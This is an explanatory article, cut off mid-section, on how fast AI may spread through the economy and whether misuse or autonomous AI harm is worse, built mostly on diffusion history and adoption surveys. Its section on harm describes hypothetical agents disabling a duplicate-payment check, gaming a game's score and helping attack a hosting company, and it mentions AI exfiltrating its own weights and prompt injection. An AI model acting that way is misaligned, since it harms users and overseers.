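# How fast advanced AI will spread through the economy, and whether misuse or autonomous AI behaviour does more harm

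## What is in dispute, and what do the terms mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks people otherwise use their minds for, such as drafting a contract, writing a program or reading an X-ray. Economists usually call it a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most of the economy comes to use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Electricity and the computer are the standard examples.

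Two disputes about the future of AI have developed together. The first is whether advanced AI will take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity and computers did, or only a few years. The second is whether more harm will come from people who misuse AI or from AI systems that do things nobody asked them to do.

### The two camps

The best-known statements of the slow and the fast answer came out two weeks apart in April 2025.

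Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy on the scale of electricity or the internet, but over decades. They also regard it as a tool that people can and should keep under their control. This is the normal technology view, which they set out in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Narayanan told Yascha Mounk in a 2026 interview that "normal" does not mean mundane or boring. In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, he and Kapoor expect the effects to come gradually even if the technology keeps improving fast.

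*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) presents the fast answer as a month-by-month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. OpenBrain trains an AI system that is unusually good at AI research, uses it to build a better one, and repeats the process, faster each time. During 2027 its systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming people at everything. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Lifland has a strong record in forecasting competitions. The team predicts that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for superhuman AI to arrive, but their median dates, by which each of them thought it as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later.

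In November 2025 the two teams published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which centres on "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They use the term for systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best humans, but faster and more cheaply. Both teams accept that AI will spread gradually until such systems exist, and that if someone built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, nothing about the result would be normal. They disagree about whether that will happen. Three of the *AI 2027* team gave medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035, a few years later than their April estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would need long practice in the real world, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

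The forecasts hardly differ in the short run. Both teams expected the world of early 2029 to look much like that of 2025, so a few years of gradual adoption would fit either forecast.

### From a model to a habit

People who argue about the speed of AI often have different events in mind, such as the release of a new model or a change in how accountants do their daily work. To separate these, Narayanan and Kapoor adapt the classic theory of how innovations spread and distinguish four stages: invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. They use legal work as a recurring example.

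Invention is the development of new AI methods, which give AI new capabilities. For example, a laboratory trains a large language model, a system that learns to produce text by processing vast amounts of it, and finds that the model can answer questions about law. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% of test takers on the bar exam. At the time it was a frontier model, one of the most capable available. OpenAI kept GPT-4 on its own servers. Other developers release open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can run and alter because the developers publish the parameters, the learned numbers that determine what a model does.

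In this scheme, innovation means making products. Lawyers' daily work differs from the bar exam, so a company has to turn the model into something they can use. It connects the model to a database of judgments, adds a search page, and builds in a check that every case the model cites exists, because language models sometimes make cases up. The model's exam score is a poor guide to whether the resulting product is any good. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the legal tasks that are easy to score, such as sorting requests by area of law, are not the ones that would change the profession. Preparing court filings might change it, but that is hard to score because two competent lawyers can disagree about what the best filing would be.

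Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use the technology. For example, an associate tries the research tool, likes it, and tells a partner, who buys licences for the office.

Diffusion is the social process by which adoption rises across an economy. After one law firm adopts an AI research tool, for example, other firms buy it. More slowly, partners rethink what they charge for research that used to take an hour and now takes five minutes, juniors find other ways to learn the trade, and courts write rules on filings that lawyers prepared with AI. No single person or firm can make all of these changes. By the end, law firms use the tool routinely and clients expect them to have it.

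Each stage also has its own kind of evidence. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, match invention with benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. Products are matched with uplift studies, which measure how much better professionals work with the tool. Surveys measure early adoption, and economic statistics measure the deeper adaptation that follows. Many misunderstandings in this debate arise when people answer a question about one stage with evidence from another.

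Two distinctions matter for reading the numbers. The first is between deployment, which makes a technology available, and diffusion, which is its spread into use. The vendor can deploy the research tool to every lawyer in the country overnight, but it diffuses only as lawyers start using it. The second is between adoption and intensity of use, which is how much adopters use a technology, for example the share of their working hours in which they use it. A firm whose lawyers open the tool once a month and a firm whose lawyers work in it all day both count as adopters.

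Narayanan and Kapoor hold that every stage has a speed limit of its own, and their critics doubt that the old limits will bind.

### Who meant it?

The dispute about harm also needs defined terms, because the same damage can have different causes. If a hospital loses its patient records, a criminal may have used an AI system to delete them, or the hospital's own AI system may have deleted them while freeing up storage.

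Misuse is harm that a person intends and uses AI to bring about. Autonomous harm is harm from an AI system's actions that no developer, operator or user intended. The distinction depends on human intent, not on how much of the work the AI did unaided. The word "autonomous" can obscure this because it suggests a machine working by itself. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line, can work by itself for a criminal, and the harm the criminal intended is still misuse.

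In a hypothetical case, an extortionist tells an AI agent to break into a hospital's network, encrypt the records and demand a ransom. The agent finds a way in, writes the code and sends the demand, while the extortionist does nothing more until the money arrives. This is misuse, even though the agent did nearly all the work.

Suppose a clerk at a wholesaler asks an AI agent to clear a backlog of unpaid invoices by Friday. The agent proposes forty steps, and the clerk approves each one without reading it. One step switches off the check for duplicate payments, which was holding up the queue, and the firm pays dozens of suppliers twice. This is autonomous harm even though a person approved every step, because nobody intended the harm.

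Some cases are hard to classify. For example, a shopkeeper tells an AI agent to knock a competitor's website offline for an afternoon. The agent attacks the company that hosts the site, which also takes down a dialysis clinic's booking system. This looks like misuse because the shopkeeper intended harm. But nobody intended to harm the clinic, so the harm to the clinic also fits the definition of autonomous harm. One could count the competitor's losses as misuse and the clinic's as autonomous harm, but the clinic would not have been harmed without the shopkeeper's malicious instruction. Anyone who counts incidents has to choose a rule for cases like this, and that choice will affect the totals for both categories.

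In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also sort risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent, but they warn that real scenarios will often mix these categories. Their example is an AI system that enlists a malicious person to help smuggle its own parameters out of the developer's hands. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers a more everyday case, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent that reads the page follows them against its user's interests. This counts as misuse because the attacker intended the harm, even though the user is innocent.

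### Accidents, misalignment and loss of control

Autonomous harm can come about by accident or through misalignment. In an accident, the system does not work as its makers designed it to. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from Epic, an American medical-records company, that was supposed to warn hospitals of sepsis. It had looked accurate in the company's own tests. In use it missed two thirds of the cases. One of the facts it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of little help to a doctor who has not yet spotted the infection. (Whether a missed warning counts as an "action" is arguable. An agent that pays a bill twice leaves no such doubt.)

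Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developer or user intended. A misaligned system may work exactly as built, and the fault lies in its goal. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game for points. It learned to score by circling one spot and hitting the same targets repeatedly, and it never finished the race.

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind draw this boundary elsewhere. They call a system misaligned when it *knowingly* causes harm against the developer's intent, and they define knowing very broadly, so that it includes learned biases. If the system had no idea it would cause harm, they call the harm a mistake, as when an agent that runs a power grid overloads a line without any information that the line needed maintenance. The invoice agent pursued a fast-moving queue when its user wanted correct payments, so it was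 misaligned by Narayanan and Kapoor's definition. Whether it was misaligned by Shah and colleagues' definition depends on what it "knew" about duplicate payments, which may be impossible to establish. Autonomous harm is the more practical category for weighing evidence, because applying it requires only finding out what the people involved intended.

Loss of control is a situation in which the people responsible for an AI system cannot reliably direct, correct or stop it. This is close to the definition in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes in full. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for the much worse situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and getting control back is extremely costly or impossible. *The Loss of Control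 Playbook* (2025) compared the European definition with the one in the safety report's previous edition. It concluded that AI systems already on the market could plausibly meet the European definition, but that it seems implausible that they would meet the other. Two people looking at the same events may therefore disagree about whether loss of control has already happened or is still hypothetical.

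A system can be misaligned without loss of control in either sense. The boat agent, for example, was misaligned, but its makers could switch it off at any time.

Most proposals for dealing with these dangers aim at either nonproliferation or resilience. Nonproliferation means limiting who can obtain a dangerous capability, for instance through export controls on chips, licences for developers, or a ban on open-weight models. Resilience is society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever its source. A hospital with offline backups can restore its records whether a criminal or its own software wiped them. The choice between the two depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which is whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more. An AI system that finds software flaws can help a bank repair them or a thief exploit them, and it is rarely obvious in advance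 who will benefit more.

### Why the two questions travel together

Both disputes depend on whether AI behaves like earlier technologies. If it does, it will spread at the pace at which people reorganise their work. Firms will try it on small matters before they trust it with large ones, people will stay in charge of it, and most of the harm will come from what people choose to do with it. Narayanan and Kapoor hold roughly this view. They assume that AI will follow the patterns of past technologies unless specific evidence suggests otherwise, and they call catastrophic misalignment speculative. If AI can instead take over the research that improves it, and then do the work of the people who would have had to adapt to it, earlier technologies are a poor guide to how fast it will spread. They are then a poor guide to its dangers too, because none of them pursued goals of its own. Kokotajlo,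 Lifland and Larsen think alignment will be vital once systems reach strong AGI, because they expect other means of control to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

A person can hold any combination of answers to these two questions. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing their worldview with that of *AI 2027* risks incoherence, but they also allow that one can accept their economic argument without their safety argument, since the two rest on largely different premises. The second point seems more accurate. For example, someone may think that law firms will need thirty years to reorganise around AI and also fear what a single AI agent could do from inside one laboratory. Another person may expect AI to take over most office work by 2030 and regard fraudsters as the main danger throughout.

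How soon advanced AI will arrive and how fast it will spread are separate questions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that one can expect AGI soon and still expect it to spread slowly. On harm, the philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that misuse and misalignment could both be catastrophic, and that work on one can aggravate the other. They think many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly raise the risk of misuse, because an AI system that faithfully does what its user intends will do so for a malicious user too.

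## How long did earlier general-purpose technologies take to spread?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, and the usual example of this pattern is the electrification of American factories. Manufacturing productivity, or output per hour of work, surged about forty years after the first central power stations opened, and economic historians have linked that surge to electric power.

*The Dynamo and the Computer*, by the economic historian Paul David (1990), used that delay to make sense of why productivity was growing no faster even as offices filled with computers. The dynamo, which generates electric current, had once looked just as disappointing. According to History News Network's summary of his argument, *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*, even a careful observer in 1900 would have seen little sign that electricity was making business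 more efficient.

### From the steam engine to the electric motor

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), which David cites, uses engineers' reports of the time to reconstruct the change. In a typical steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the long shafts to shorter ones, and more belts connected the shorter shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

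Thomas Edison began selling electricity in 1882, and the first electric motor to drive factory machinery probably started work a year later. At first, manufacturers replaced the steam engine with a motor and left everything else alone. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. This made sense, since the shafts were already there and the owners knew their faults. But it changed little about how a mill worked, and steam usually remained cheaper in plants that needed a lot of power.

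During the 1890s some manufacturers switched to group drive, in which each cluster of machines had its own motor and short shaft. General Electric's plant at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 workshops. Factories could stop the motor in an idle workshop and place machines that did related jobs together. Group drive typically cut a factory's coal use by 20 to 25%. But energy made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product, so the saving came to less than 1% of total costs, which gave manufacturers little reason to rebuild their factories.

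The next step was unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. Most engineers in the 1890s advised against it for all but the largest machines. A group motor only has to meet the average load of its group, but a machine's own motor has to meet that machine's peak, so unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity. In return, managers could arrange the floor as they liked. They could put machines in the order in which the work passed through them, and with no shafts overhead they could run cranes anywhere in the building. The US Government Printing Office fitted in forty more presses without adding any floor area. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, an engineering professor, summed up what manufacturers had reported: output often rose by 20 or 30% or even more, with the same space, machinery and workforce. (Firms that were pleased with their motors were presumably the keenest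 to report on them, so the typical gain may have been smaller.)

Many factory owners were slow to abandon group drive, in which one motor powers several machines through a shaft. It still had vigorous defenders in 1926, and a shoe factory in Maine used electricity to turn its old shafts until 1962. Across American manufacturing, electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and about 78% in 1929. Productivity surged late in this process. In the figures that Devine reproduces, output per hour rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919, and by 72% between 1919 and 1929.

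National totals like these cannot show that electricity caused the surge, and Devine claims only that they are consistent with what the engineers reported. Better evidence is scarce because the original factory returns from the Census of Manufacturing were lost, as *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) explains. *Powering Up productivity* tries to get around this problem by using factories' proximity to early hydroelectric plants. Contrary to the usual story, it found that the gains in labour productivity came quickly and lasted, and that organisational changes soon accompanied them. Both accounts can be right if factories gained within a few years of switching to electricity, but most factories took decades to switch. The forty-year delay would then be due more to late adoption than to factories being slow to learn how to use electricity.

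### Computers and the internet

Esposito and Zhang (2026) compile the equivalent figures for later technologies in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*. The first mass-market personal computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977. According to the US Census Bureau, 25% of employed adults used a computer at work in 1984, 37% in 1989, 46% in 1993 and 56% in 2003. The question covered any computer, so some workers counted in 1984 were probably using terminals connected to larger machines that offices already had. Personal computers may therefore have spread more slowly at first than these figures suggest.

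The internet spread faster than the PC. It opened to commerce in 1995, and 16% of employed adults used it at work in 1997, 26% in 2000, and 42% in both 2001 and 2003. The jump of 16 points in about a year is large enough that a change in the survey may account for some of it. The gap was wider at home, where internet access reached roughly 40% of American households in five years, while PC ownership took 22 years to reach that level. One likely reason is that many households already had a computer and a telephone line, and needed little more than a subscription.

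David's comparison also implied that computers were slow to repay the investment in them. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, a later defence of his thesis, attributes part of the delay to the time and money firms had to spend on learning, and to the wait for further inventions that would make the new machines useful.

### The S-shaped curve

Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up, and slows again as the technology runs out of new users. The standard formula for this is the logistic curve:

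share(t) = K / (1 + exp(-b(t - t0)))

Here share(t) is the proportion of people or firms that use the technology in year t. K is the ceiling, the share at which adoption levels off. The midpoint t0 is the year in which adoption reaches half the ceiling, and b sets how steep the curve is. exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, express the same curve as a rule that growth is proportional to the current level multiplied by the fraction of the ceiling still unfilled. When there are few users, almost the whole ceiling is unfilled, so growth is close to exponential. If b is 0.15 a year, for example, the share at first rises by about 16% a year. Near the ceiling, few people are left to adopt, so growth slows toward zero.

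A convenient measure of speed is the time adoption takes to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. It follows from the formula in three steps:

- At 10% of the ceiling, 1 + exp(-b(t - t0)) equals 10, so exp(-b(t - t0)) equals 9 and t = t0 - ln(9)/b, where ln is the natural logarithm.
- At 90%, 1 + exp(-b(t - t0)) equals 10/9, so exp(-b(t - t0)) equals 1/9 and t = t0 + ln(9)/b.
- The gap between the two dates is 2 × ln(9)/b, which equals ln(81)/b, or about 4.39/b.

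On a logistic curve with growth rate b, adoption takes about 29 years to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling if b is 0.15 a year, and about 10 years if b is 0.44. Factory electrification was close to the slower case. A curve with a ceiling of 100% that passes through 5% in 1899 and 78% in 1929 has a b of about 0.14, so the same rise takes about 31 years.

The formula is much less useful for forecasting, because nobody knows the ceiling in advance. For computers at work, a curve through the 1984 and 2003 figures takes 62 years to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling if K is 100%, meaning that everyone would eventually have used one, but only 28 years if K is 60%. The 60% curve also comes within about a percentage point of the 1989 and 1993 figures, while the 100% curve is well below them, so the lower ceiling fits better in hindsight. There was no way to tell in 1984, because early in a technology's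 spread a fast rise to a low ceiling can look nearly the same as a slower rise to a high one.

### When does the clock start?

Any claim that one technology spread faster than another also depends on when each began. Esposito and Zhang, who both work at the company micro1, try to compare four technologies on the same timeline. They distinguish the breakthrough, the first usable product and the mass standard, but don't give all three dates for every technology.

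| Technology | Breakthrough | First usable product | Mass standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Edison's lamp and first New York power station, 1879–82 | Niagara transmission line, 1896 | – |
| Personal computer | Microprocessor, 1971 | Apple II and two rivals, 1977 | IBM PC, 1981 |
| Internet | – | Commercial internet, 1995 | – |
| Generative AI | AlexNet, 2012 | GPT-2, 2019 | ChatGPT, 2022 |

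Esposito and Zhang measure adoption from a technology's first usable product. By that measure, generative AI had reached 45% of employed adults in the United States after seven years, about the same share as the internet at that point. Computers took 16 years to reach that share.

The gap between how long AI and the computer took to spread depends a good deal on the starting event. The next table gives the years each took to reach about 45% of workers. Computers reached that share in 1993 and generative AI in the second quarter of 2026.

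| Counting from | Computer | Generative AI | AI faster by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 22 years | 13.5 years | 1.6 |
| First usable product | 16 years | 7 years | 2.3 |
| Mass standard | 12 years | 3.5 years | 3.4 |

AI spread faster than the computer in every row, but the size of its lead depends on the starting event. Comparisons that mix rows can give very different answers. Dating the computer from the microprocessor and AI from ChatGPT makes AI look six times as fast, while dating the computer from the IBM PC and AI from AlexNet makes AI look slightly slower.

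The figure for electricity is just as sensitive to the choice of start date. Electricity overtook steam as the main source of factory power by 1920, which was 38 years after Edison's first sales but only 24 years after the Niagara line. Factories had been running on electric motors for more than a decade before Niagara, so 1896 seems late for a first usable product. GPT-2 seems early for AI, since few people can have used it for their work. Starting electricity earlier or AI later would widen AI's lead.

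The figures also use different units, since those for computers and AI count workers who use the technology at all, while those for factories measure the capacity of machinery. A clerk who opened a spreadsheet once a week counted as a computer user, but installing one small motor in a mill barely changed the electricity figure.

### First use and heavy use

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated adoption lags, the years between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country, for 15 technologies in 166 countries, using data from 1820 to 2003. The average lag was 47 years (45 in the published version, Comin and Hobijn 2010) and the median was 35. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the method to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years.

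The adoption times behind these averages vary widely. Steamships, motor ships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries in the sample, while PCs and the internet took less than 15 years. Most of the variation came from differences between technologies, and much less from differences between countries.

Nobody recorded the date of first use for most of these cases, so Comin and Hobijn inferred it from the shape of each country's usage curve. In their model, use of a technology grows steeply just after a country adopts it and then flattens, so a steep curve points to recent adoption. The estimated adoption dates for steam and motor ships were 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The method failed in nearly a third of the 1,278 cases, where it implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before it was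 invented. Comin and Hobijn dropped those cases, along with some whose estimates were imprecise, and based their results on the remaining 836.

A country can adopt a technology early and still not use it widely. Comin and Mestieri (2014), in *If Technology has Arrived Everywhere, why Has Income Diverged?*, followed 25 technologies over two centuries. Poor countries narrowed the gap with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies, but fell further behind in how widely they used them. In the final version of the paper, published in 2018, Comin and Mestieri conclude that differences in adoption lags explain much of the divergence between rich and poor countries in the nineteenth century, and that differences in intensity of use explain the divergence in the twentieth.

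Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, also found that technologies stop following the logistic curve once one measures how much people use them as well as whether they do. For example, the share of households with a telephone cannot pass 100%, but the number of calls per household can keep growing after every home has one.

Even a good measure of how intensively firms use a technology can miss the most important change, which is how they reorganise their work around it. The Taftville mill ran 1,200 looms from a single electric motor, so by horsepower it was a heavy user of electricity, but it had not yet reorganised anything.

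### How far the past can guide a forecast

The historical record rules out a fixed limit on how fast technologies spread. Railways took a century to reach half the world's countries and the internet took less than 15 years, so "technologies take decades" is at best a loose generalisation. In at least one case, which historians have studied closely, a working invention took a long time to have its full economic effect.

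This history is weak evidence about how likely such a delay is. Electricity and the computer are only two cases, chosen because they succeeded. Comin and Hobijn have far more data, but their list includes MRI scanners and a method of making steel, which are not general-purpose technologies, and the adoption of railways in 166 countries does not give 166 independent observations. The costs of adoption also varied too much for a simple average to be very informative. A factory owner who wanted the full benefit of unit drive had to buy dozens of motors and might have to move every machine, whereas an office that wanted the internet in 1998 could often use the computers and telephone lines it already had. AI services also run largely on equipment that firms already own, although that does not make reorganising the work any cheaper.

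The trend towards shorter lags is probably the best historical reason to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. Comin and Hobijn found that for every ten years later a technology was invented, the average lag between its invention and its adoption by a country was 4.3 years shorter. Lags shortened at almost the same rate before and after 1950, so the trend began long before the digital age.

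How far to extend this trend is open to dispute. Comin and Hobijn point out that it cannot continue forever. If one technology has a lag of ten years, another invented 25 years later would, on this trend, have to spread before it existed. The data may also make recent inventions appear to have spread faster than they did. They end in 2003, and the study left out any case with ten or fewer annual observations, so countries that adopted the PC or the internet late are missing from the sample.

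By Esposito and Zhang's dates, electricity took 14 years to go from breakthrough to first usable product, while the personal computer and AI each took six. The PC and AI then each took about four years to go from first product to mass standard. By these dates, AI's lead over the PC comes from how quickly workers took it up after it reached the market.

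## How many people and firms use AI, and why do the surveys disagree?

The 45% figure for American workers in that comparison is a survey estimate, and other surveys give different numbers. Estimates of AI use among firms range from about a quarter of American employers to nearly nine in ten organisations worldwide, mostly because researchers surveyed different groups and counted different things as use.

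### Counting people

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 every quarter since August 2024 about generative AI, which creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Management Science, 2026), they report that 45% of this age group used it in late 2024. Among workers, 27% had used it for their job in the previous week, 10% on every workday and 17% on some workdays.

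They then compared generative AI with the personal computer and the internet, measuring each from its first mass-market product. Generative AI spread faster at work than the PC did, and its lead was wider when they counted use for any purpose. The project's website, Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, now reports a threefold lead over the PC at work. AI's lead would be smaller with an earlier starting point.

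The later waves show growth. Work use was 33% in August 2024, dipped to 31% the next quarter, and then rose every quarter to 45% in May 2026, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026). Use for any purpose rose from 45% to 62% over the same period in their companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026).

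In August 2026 the overall figure was 60.8%, a point lower. With 5,000 to 6,000 respondents, chance can move the result by more than a point, so growth may have paused or the change may be noise. For use at work, the tracker gives 40.5% in one place and about 44% in another. The two figures seem to measure different things, so neither can safely be compared with May's 45% to show a fall.

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49% of the 5,119 American adults surveyed in February 2026 said they ever use chatbots such as ChatGPT, and 24% said they do so daily. Bick and his co-authors found that 58% used generative AI in the same quarter, but they exclude everyone over 64. Pew includes this group, only 23% of whom use chatbots. If people aged 65 and over make up a little more than a fifth of adults, Pew's figure for younger adults is about 56%, almost the same as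 the figure from Bick and his co-authors.

Pew's 2024 figure was 33%. The rise since then is probably large, but Pew also changed its question. In 2024 it asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had "ever used" one. It now asks whether people ever use one.

Half of the 23,717 US employees the polling company Gallup surveyed in February 2026 used AI at work, as Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* (2026) reports. By May the figure was 52%, up from 21% in 2023, according to *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026), an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Gallup's figures are somewhat higher than Bick and colleagues', perhaps because "AI" covers more than generative AI and because Gallup counts people who use it only a few times a year.

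By contrast, Jonathan Hartley of Stanford University and colleagues found that the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46% in June 2025 to 37% in September, as Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported that autumn. It seems unlikely that so many workers stopped using it in three months. Bick and colleagues recorded 35% in the second quarter of 2025 and 37% in the third, which matches Hartley's September figure but not his June one, so the June figure looks like an outlier.

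The surveys still disagree, though. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026), a monitor that tracks several surveys side by side, shows Hartley's series falling while Gallup's and Bick's climb towards 50%. The monitor's headline figure, 62% of Americans in May 2026, should not count as additional evidence, because it matches Bick and colleagues' result for that month and their survey is among the monitor's sources.

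| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | When | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues | US adults aged 18–64 | Generative AI for any purpose | May 2026 | 62% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults of all ages | Ever using a chatbot | February 2026 | 49% |
| Gallup, via 24 Chasa | US employees | AI at work | May 2026 | 52% |
| Bick and colleagues | US workers aged 18–64 | Generative AI for the job | May 2026 | 45% |
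| Hartley and colleagues, via Mint | Americans, about their work | Generative AI at work | September 2025 | 37% |

National averages also depend on sampling the right mix of occupations, because AI use varies widely between jobs. Bick and his co-authors pooled answers from nearly 14,000 workers and found that 87% of computer and information research scientists use generative AI at work, compared with 5% of animal caretakers (*What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Equitable Growth, 2026). A sample with too many office workers will therefore overstate adoption.

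It is also risky to guess how many workers use AI from the nature of their job. About 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers said they used it, roughly double what common measures of a job's "exposure" to AI would predict. Among medical secretaries the figure was 17%, while one such measure predicted 61%. The researchers suggest that privacy rules and the consequences of errors limit AI use in jobs that involve sensitive records.

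### Counting firms

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey comes closest to a count of all American employers. The Bureau draws a sample of 1.2 million businesses each year and sends questions to 200,000 of them every two weeks, so each firm gets the survey about once every twelve weeks. Around 20,000 answer each round. The sample excludes farms, railways, businesses without employees and a few other kinds of business, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026). IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that in the first half of October 2026, 24.6% of firms said they had used AI in some business function during the previous two weeks.

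Ramp, a financial technology company, can see what its business customers buy. In September 2026, 55.9% of the American businesses in its data paid for an AI product or service, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), a comparison of the main business figures. Unlike a survey answer, this figure doesn't depend on what people remember or what they understand by "AI". But Ramp's customers are not a random sample of businesses, and its data miss free tools and anything a firm buys elsewhere. The data also include subscriptions that nobody uses.

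In May and June 2026 the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries, and nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. Benaich points out that 36% of respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world output, which does not correct for firm size.

*Firm Data on AI* (2026), an academic survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, also gives a high figure, with 69% of firms using AI. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues used business panels run by central banks, so they know who their respondents are. In the Hoover Institution's version of the paper, Davis and his co-authors cite McKinsey's previous survey, which gave a figure of 88%, as an example of a paid internet survey in which it is unclear whether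 the respondents are executives.

A selected sample can make AI use look more common than it is. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of 2,473 small-business owners who had been through Goldman Sachs's training programme used AI in August 2026. In the Census survey, under a quarter of firms with fewer than 50 employees did. Owners who apply for a business course run by an investment bank are presumably more ambitious than most, and they may have learned about AI on the course.

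| Source | Who answered | What counted as use | When | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, via IBTimes UK | US employers | AI in any business function, past two weeks | October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Ramp, via Benaich | Ramp's US business customers | A payment for AI that month | September 2026 | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives in four countries | Active use of AI | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% |
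| Goldman Sachs, via The Tribune | Owners who took its programme | AI in the business | August 2026 | 86% |
| McKinsey, via Benaich | 1,719 people in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

### Why the firm figures are so far apart

Weighting is the easiest difference between the surveys to measure. If a town's only employers are nine shops with ten staff each and a hospital with 910, and only the hospital uses AI, then 10% of employers have adopted AI but 91% of workers have an employer that uses it. Neither figure measures how many workers use AI themselves.

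*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper that uses the Census data, found that 18% of US firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, so that a firm with 1,000 workers counts a hundred times as much as one with ten, the share was 32%. The weighted share is higher because large firms are the most likely to use AI. Firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of US firms but provide 56% of the jobs, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note on why the surveys disagree.

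At about the same time, the American part of Yotzov and colleagues' survey gave an employment-weighted share of 78%. Allen thinks such gaps are probably due mostly to differences in samples and in what the researchers were counting. That doesn't seem to hold for this pair, because weighting the Census answers by employment closes only 14 of the 60 points between 18% and 78%. The other 46 points are left to be explained by differences in the questions and in who answered them.

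The survey questions differ. The executives saw a list of seven technologies that included robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing with machine learning, and a firm that used any of them counted as an AI user. When Allen looks only at large language models, the share drops from 78% to 54%. The Census Bureau asks only about the past two weeks, so a firm that last used AI months ago would answer no. The Bureau also intended its original question to capture significant use, and Allen suggests that firms that remember that version may still think a few chatbot queries don't count.

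Survey results also depend on who answers. A chief executive should know whether the company has bought an AI system, but a bookkeeper who completes a government questionnaire may not. In late 2025, about 10 or 11% of Census respondents answered that they did not know. Executives have reasons to exaggerate, since boards and investors now like to hear about AI. Staff sometimes use chatbots without telling anyone, so surveys of managers would underestimate AI use. Allen doubts that this still matters much when so many executives report that their firms use AI.

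In all of these surveys, a firm counts as an AI user even if only one employee uses a chatbot to write advertisements. In the Census data, 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions.

### How the Census question changed

Both sides quote the Census series, and the Bureau has reworded its AI question twice. In September 2023 it began asking businesses whether they had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". At first only 3 to 5% of firms in each size group said yes.

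In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of these data that appeared to show AI use declining. Among firms with at least 250 employees, use had fallen from a peak of around 14% in the summer to about 12%. Tech.co's *US Census Bureau* called it the first significant and consistent decline since AI became popular. In November Mint reported its own estimate that the employment-weighted share had fallen by a percentage point, to 11%, and described demand as "surprisingly flimsy".

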